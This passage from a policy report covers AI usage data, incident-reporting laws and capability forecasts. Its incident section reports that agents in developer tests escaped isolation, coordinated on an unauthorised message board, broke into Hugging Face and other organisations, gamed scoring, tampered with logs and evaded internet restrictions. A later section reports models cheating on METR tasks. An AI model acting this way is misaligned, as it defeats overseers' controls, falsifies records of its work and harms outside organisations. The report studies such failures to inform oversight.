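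Surveys of firms and of users also give different impressions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In Anthropic's survey of its own users, 86% said they worked faster. Both results can be accurate, because time that an employee saves may not increase what the firm sells, and Anthropic's respondents were unusually heavy users of AI. About 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

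Counts of harmful requests don't measure the harm that results. A developer that counts 5,000 requests for scam emails doesn't know how many emails the users sent or how many people lost money. If the count later falls, there may be fewer scams, or scammers may have learned to describe the emails as marketing.

### What the records leave out

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer receives no record of what they do. This is a serious gap in the data on misuse, because someone blocked by one company can switch to such a model. The company then sees the harmful requests disappear and may conclude that its safeguard worked, while the total harm stays the same.

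Even one company's published data can leave out important customers. Anthropic excluded business accounts from its Clio results, and its contracts with some organisations also keep their conversations out of safety analysis. The Economic Index covers some traffic from Anthropic's API, but when another company builds a product on Claude, Anthropic may see only the requests and not the people using the product.

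Usage data also may not show what happens after a conversation ends. A person who follows bad advice about a medicine, for example, may never return to the chat. Someone planning an attack can divide the work among models from different developers, so that each developer sees only harmless questions. Usage data also can't show what would have happened without AI, because the person might have found the same information in a library. Finding that out requires a comparison group, as in the uplift trials.

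The developer also decides what to publish. As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged, companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Companies can also choose flattering categories or delay publication until the figures look better. Anthropic's 154-page misuse report of September 2026 drew on cases that the company had disrupted, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026). Readers can't tell from such a report, even a candid one, how much misuse the company failed to stop.

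Improvements in method can also make trends harder to see. For its March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled usage from 5 to 12 February. This coincided with the release of a new model, so some of the activity may have come from people trying it out. Continuous sampling fixes this problem but makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

Privacy limits how much detail anyone can publish. A table of what people in a large country ask about reveals little about any individual, but one that combines a small town, an occupation and an illness could identify someone. Clio didn't support analysis by location in 2024, but Anthropic now offers a public dashboard that covers every US state and hundreds of occupations. This detail is useful to state governments, but each further breakdown creates smaller groups and requires stricter rules about which figures to withhold. Publishing totals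 can also harm a community without identifying anyone in it, for instance if they show that people from one neighbourhood often ask about debt.

### Uses in making rules

Usage data can help a regulator decide where to look first. In spring 2026, 39.7% of American firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A regulator with few inspectors might reasonably assign more of them to banks than to shops.

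How often a system is used for a task is only a starting point for judging how much that use matters. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions for a study released in November 2026. Data analysis accounted for about a third of the sessions with Claude, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Likewise, a rare use in a hospital may deserve more attention than a common one in an advertising agency.

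Usage data can also help show whether a rule changed behaviour, because continuous sampling can detect changes in use around a specific date. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by 16 April they had dropped sharply.

The regulator would still need to compare the data with data from places without the rule. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refer people with serious debts to free advice, and the share of debt conversations with such a referral rises from 10% to 40%. If the share also rises from 10% to 30% in states without the rule, the rule probably accounts for about 10 of the 30 points, and the rest may come from a model update. Even then, the data would show only that chatbots gave more referrals, and the regulator would need other evidence to find out whether fewer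 people went bankrupt.

According to WorkTraining, the US Small Business Administration has used the Census Bureau's business survey to assess the effects of regulatory changes.

### Required reporting and access for researchers

Most public usage data comes from developers who chose to release it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposed that governments collect data on how people use AI and connect it with data on incidents and effects. A government could require developers to report agreed totals at fixed intervals, so that they could not leave out periods with unfavorable data.

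Another possibility is to let approved researchers ask their own questions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Researchers don't have to receive the conversations themselves. For the ChatGPT study, the team, which included David Deming, then a Harvard economist, matched usage with job categories in a secure "clean room" where only aggregated results were available. This shows that such access is feasible, but OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily, and a researcher with a less welcome question would have no right to the same access.

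Developers can object that such duties would endanger their users' privacy. The objection is strong against handing raw conversations to a government, which might use them to find critics or migrants. It is much weaker against sharing totals that leave out small groups, since companies already publish such totals about their own users. People may still confide less in a chatbot if they know that outsiders study its records, even in aggregate, and no technical safeguard can entirely prevent that effect.

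The commercial objection to disclosing usage data is stronger for some figures than for others. A rival could learn something from the exact number of customers in each industry, but hardly anything from a detector's error rate. A regulator could therefore receive the customer numbers in confidence and publish the error rate.

Mandatory reporting could also backfire, because a company that risks a fine for every harmful conversation it finds has a reason to look less carefully or delete its records sooner. A reporting rule should therefore first require the company to disclose what share of traffic it examines, which customers it leaves out, how often its detectors are wrong, and how many flags people reviewed. It should also require the company to run the old and new methods side by side for a while whenever it changes a detector or a category. The Census Bureau's jump from 10% to 17% shows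 how misleading a data series can be without that overlap.

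## Incident reports

An incident report describes one occasion when an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Unlike a test, it can prove that a failure happened under real conditions. Sceptics can discount an agent's takeover of a simulated network by arguing that a real network would have been harder to attack, but that argument fails once an agent has broken into a real company. A single well-documented case is also enough to refute a claim that a safeguard can't fail.

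Incident reports can't provide a failure rate. Suppose a regulator receives 12 reports in one year of agents deleting customers' files. If agents carried out 10 million tasks and companies reported every deletion, the rate is about one in 830,000 tasks. If agents carried out 1 million tasks and companies reported only one deletion in ten, the rate is about one in 8,300, a hundred times higher. The regulator usually knows neither the number of tasks nor the share of incidents that companies report.

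### Tests that reached real companies

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 came from developers' own tests. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

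*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and at least one refused because it considered the attack malicious. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

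On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations dated back to April and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

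Disclosure was much faster for an incident on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported this within about five days, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face attack more than six weeks after it happened, and the public learned of Anthropic's earliest cases after about three months.

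In several of these incidents, the test itself caused the harm. The reduced safeguards, good tools and large token budgets that make a test more informative also make an escape more dangerous, so a standard that requires thorough elicitation should require equally thorough containment.

Developers may also learn of an escape only by searching old records. OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack ended, so its live monitoring evidently hadn't alerted staff in time. The outside investigators examined events from 26 June, 11 days before the start of the period OpenAI defined as the incident. A developer with no incidents to report may not have searched its logs. A standard could require developers to search past runs whenever they discover that an agent has escaped.

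Logs may show what happened but not why. METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggested narrower ones that could establish basic facts sooner.

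The developer's terms of access affect how far such an investigation can go. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong still considered the terms far too restrictive. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require it after serious incidents.

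### What developers must report, and by when

The table compares the two American state laws, the EU code and the ten voluntary American practices of October 2026. California's definitions come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the definitions in New York's RAISE Act come from the bill text published by the New York State Senate.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline for the first report |
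|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
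| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| October practices | A "control incident" or "near-miss" | None |

Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

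The state definitions leave out some serious events. For example, the theft of a frontier model is not by itself a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days to report it. The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so a developer can't avoid the duty by declining to sign the code. The European Commission has published a reporting form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

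The October practices define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it. According to the National Law Review, an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in an email that the agent reads. If an agent transfers a customer's money because of such an email, the customer still loses the money, but the event isn't primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators tell whether an agent departed from its instructions or was hijacked.

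### The Hugging Face attack under each set of rules

OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July. The EU code would have required it to report the attack, as a serious cybersecurity breach, by 25 July. The code covers development before release, though lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a model that never reaches the European market.

The Californian duty to report is less clear. There were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deceptive models seems relevant. That clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and the agents tried to tamper with logs. The dispute would probably be about whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. If the RAISE Act had been in force, the same argument would have applied, with a deadline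 of 23 July.

The attack fits the October definition of a control incident best, because the agents acted without instructions and defeated the measures meant to isolate them. But the October practices came out three months later and are voluntary, so they create no duty to report.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state must give the governor and legislature an annual summary without company names, and New York must do the same from 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be informative may also let readers guess which company it describes.

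New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but these fines apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A U.S. Senate bill would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

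### The ten October practices

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They group them into five stages:

- Prepare: Give agents only the access they need, and assume that they will find weaknesses in the controls. Assess the risks before a run, and prepare to stop the agents quickly.
- Detect: Define what each agent may do, and monitor its actions, reasoning and network traffic. Test the monitors too, and keep agents from interfering with them.
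- Respond: Shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones, while preserving the models and logs as evidence. Have people verify the key facts, and use models from a different family to cross-check them.
- Recover: Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. If the incident happened in training, avoid a fix that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect in future.
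- Report: Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, and meet any legal duties to notify the government. Voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public where appropriate.

The advice to investigate similar agents is particularly relevant to the Hugging Face attack, where stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others running. The recovery advice addresses the less obvious danger that a model trained not to mention forbidden actions in its reasoning may keep taking them while giving monitors fewer warning signs.

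### Why the number of reports rises

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents reported

Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks in a year, with two incidents per million tasks, and developers report 20% of the incidents. That gives 200 incidents and 40 reports. The table shows four ways the number of reports could double the next year.

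| What changed | Tasks | Incidents per million | Share reported | Actual incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | 200 million | 2 | 20% | 400 | 80 |
| More incidents per task | 100 million | 4 | 20% | 400 | 80 |
| Better reporting | 100 million | 2 | 40% | 200 | 80 |
| Safer agents and much better reporting | 100 million | 1 | 80% | 100 | 80 |

A regulator who saw only the 80 reports might tighten the rules in the last case, just as the agents had become safer.

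Aviation tries to separate these explanations by making it safer to report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots and other staff describe near-misses, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

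In aviation, protecting people who report near-misses makes them more willing to do so, and near-misses are common enough to reveal a pattern before anyone dies. Accident rates provide a check on these reports, because airlines can hardly hide a crash and the number of flights is known. If near-miss reports double while accidents per flight stay level, better reporting is a likely explanation. But NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

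AI developers could report the number of agent tasks alongside their near-misses. Auditors could search a random sample of logs to estimate the share of near-misses that a developer reports. If they found 50 near-misses and the developer had reported 20 of them, the share would be roughly 40%, although the auditors would miss some too.

Current rules provide only parts of such a system. The state laws don't require separate near-miss reports, and the EU code asks for near-miss data only to help explain a serious incident. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at covered companies, but the RAISE Act does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish continuous information sharing from formal reports to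 an authority. Near-misses seem better suited to information sharing, because developers will probably share more if they aren't reporting to a body that can fine them.

### Liability, security and overload

Developers worry that an incident report will be used against them in court. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says this principle may not hold in practice. The National Law Review expects the October definitions to influence lawsuits, and advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal confidentiality. This may protect a company but could also discourage it from sharing what it learned. One compromise would be to bar courts from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available. An injured person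 would then be no worse off than if the company had not reported the incident.

An incident report could show attackers how to repeat the incident. This is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government office that can keep them confidential. Keeping an incident secret also creates a security risk, because other developers may have the same weakness. Officials have to protect the reports, since a collection of them would be an attractive target for hackers.

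Reporting could take engineers away from an emergency and overwhelm officials with minor cases. The EU code reduces this burden by letting developers leave the analysis of causes out of the first report. They then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. They can also combine similar incidents in one report. California initially asks for only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

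Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort incident information, but they also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Most of California's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the state is probably more likely to receive too few reports than too many. It could add a periodic count of less serious incidents and near-misses, and keep the 15-day deadline for serious ones.

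## Trends and forecasts

Usage data and incident reports describe existing models, but a law also has to fit models that nobody has built yet. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California has until 2029 to finish its register of AI auditors. Developers will probably replace their frontier models several times before then, so a legislator who sets a threshold now is relying on a guess, stated or not, about future models.

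*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts prediction and modelling as evidence for policy, alongside observed harms. Most predictions about frontier AI start from a trend in what models can do.

### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours.

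METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. **Time people.** Skilled people attempt each task, with extra pay for speed or success. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. **Run the models.** Each model attempts the same tasks, and METR records its successes and failures.
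3. **Fit a curve.** METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time, and β is how steeply success falls.
4. **Read off the horizon.** When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows.

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 26% of the time.

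The measured time horizon depends on the tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the same GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had overstated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. METR treats its estimates of how long tasks take humans as exact, although they often come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these estimates and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less affected because an error that doubles every horizon leaves it unchanged. However, if METR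 gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, which could also bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

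### Epoch's index and UK AISI's cyber series

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an overall ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the published scores. The statistical models described earlier do much the same with individual questions. Because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

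A single index score can hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days, and 16.4 points about every 111 days.

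However, a point does not stand for a fixed amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Nobody has such a scale for AI capability, so it is hard to say whether a five-point rise today is as big an improvement as one in 2023.

UK AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, again measured by how long the tasks take people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the newest models were above that trend line, so a regulator who had planned around the eight-month figure would have underestimated their hacking ability within half a year. This series bears more directly on a specific danger than Epoch's index does, but its tasks, like the simulated networks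 discussed earlier, mostly lack real defences.

### Three dates from one table

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 in March. Suppose a legislator starts from 12 hours in February and wants to know when a model will reach 40 hours, a full working week. The horizon would have to double log₂(40/12), or about 1.74, times. METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on the first year of data included.

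| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 40 hours | Horizon two years after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 341 days (January 2027) | About 160 hours, or four working weeks |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 228 days (September 2026) | About 570 hours, or 14 working weeks |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 155 days (July 2026) | About 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years |

This spread comes entirely from the choice of starting year. Horizons grew more slowly before 2024, so a line fitted from 2019 shows slower growth than one fitted from 2024. The shorter period is more up to date but includes fewer models, so one unusual model can change the slope more.

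The choice also depends on why growth sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their spending on computing power. If that is right, the line from 2024 describes a temporary burst.

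It is still hard to tell which line was best. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. By mid-November 2026, the slowest line would have reached about 33 hours and the fastest about 110, so Todd's estimate fits the slowest best. But he converted it from an index that Anthropic calculates for its models, and nobody had measured those horizons directly.

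### Has progress sped up again?

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

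Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic argued that this evidence could help competitors speed up their research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that critics already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Even the public data points can be read in several ways. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that the data also fitted well with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending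 and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. That conflicts with METR's emphasis on AI assistance, and the redactions make the disagreement harder to resolve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. Epoch cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

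### The measurement ceiling

As models' time horizons grow, METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The larger set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more. If a model completes about half of those 31, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is about 18 percentage points, even if the tasks are independent. Some of the human times are also estimates, because nobody completed those tasks.

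METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it reported Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

Cheating by models makes their abilities even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under a treatment between the two, such as leaving them out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

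The highest reading is about 25 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress, and it comes entirely from one decision about how to score cheating. A law with a 40-hour threshold would exempt the model on the lowest reading and cover it on the other two. Neither the highest nor the lowest reading is right in general, because a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task.

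On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks can be used to test more capable models, but each one takes more work to build and to time. If a task takes a month, timing three people takes three months of skilled work, and by then the task may be too easy to test the best models.

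### Test tasks and real work

Time horizons are measured on test tasks, which usually have clear instructions and clear criteria for success, while much real work has neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models did badly on the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

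Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The largest body of counter-evidence comes from the developers. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long.

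Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code they are working on. Somebody who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster, but allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Some of the rest may come from the choice of tasks, because employees don't choose at random which work to give an agent.

The OpenAI data also shows rapid improvement. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June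 and October than the forecasts implied. Both findings can be true, since a model can get much better at long tasks that it usually fails while remaining unreliable on short ones.

For safety rules, the gap between tests and real work matters more for some dangers than others. Hacking resembles METR's tasks because it usually ends in clear success or failure, while running a whole research programme without people depends far more on judgement. A long time horizon on these tasks is therefore better evidence that a model can help with a cyberattack than that it can replace a laboratory's scientists.

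### How compute thresholds age

Thresholds based on computing power, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and the 10^26 in California's SB 53, rely on an implicit forecast about efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computing power needed falls to a tenth in about 2.1 years. A capability that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would then need about 10^25 in 2028, so a developer could reach it while staying well below California's threshold.

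In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold drop each year. A tenfold drop would take about 27 months at the central estimate, 17 months at the fast end and 47 months at the slow end. They measured how well models predict text, so the estimate leaves out much of what developers have since gained from training models to reason and use tools.

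A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes too broad over time. As developers spend more on computing power, models that are no longer near the frontier will exceed it. The threshold can still miss a dangerous model that is small and efficient.

Legislators could lower the threshold automatically each year, but any formula is risky because estimates of efficiency gains vary. If California divided its threshold by three every year, it would be 81 times lower after four years. If efficiency had doubled only every 14 months, dividing the threshold by about 11 over that period would have been enough, and many developers would face duties meant for frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide a way to update the number and to replace the measure if it stops working.

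### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts combine trends with judgement about whether they will continue. Some have overestimated the pace of progress and others have underestimated it. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought fairly plausible for that year had not arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a year later Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Before it studied Anthropic, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

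The table also includes *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and a forecast of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compared that forecast with the actual result.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, coding benchmark | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month | Too fast |
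| *AI 2027*, accelerating curve | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 4 hours in early 2026 | A few months too fast |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario | 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| Horizon without written reasoning | Could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 | Too slow |
| Greenblatt, research speed-up in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Probably too slow |

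The second row shows the risk of judging a forecast early. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's discussion took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours only a few months after the predicted date. The comparison is not exact because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Five forecasts that people happened to discuss can't show whether forecasters in general are too optimistic or too cautious. Of these five, the forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred, and the ones overtaken by events in 2026 predicted slower progress, so a forecaster who corrects for last year's mistake may make the opposite one.

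Larger groups average out some individual errors. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions, was 2047. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the estimate in July was October 2032. The Metaculus date differs from the institute's partly because of definitions, since the institute required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

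None of these groups has a track record to check for more distant events. A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark scores well does not necessarily have skill at predicting AGI, and the question about AGI may stay open for decades.

Forecasters also influence one another and often rely on the same evidence. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project concluded that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would probably come in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones described such short-term fears as outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks. A regulator should not treat several forecasts as independent evidence when the forecasters changed their dates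 after reading the same heavily redacted report.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%. He recommended plans that would work whether or not it happens that soon, because small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

### What a trend can justify

A trend is good evidence for how often to review a rule. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter suggested a review about every two years. At METR's three doubling times, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 13 to nearly 300 in that period, compared with about two to four in six months. A half-yearly check of the thresholds is therefore easier to defend, even if the full rule is reviewed less often.

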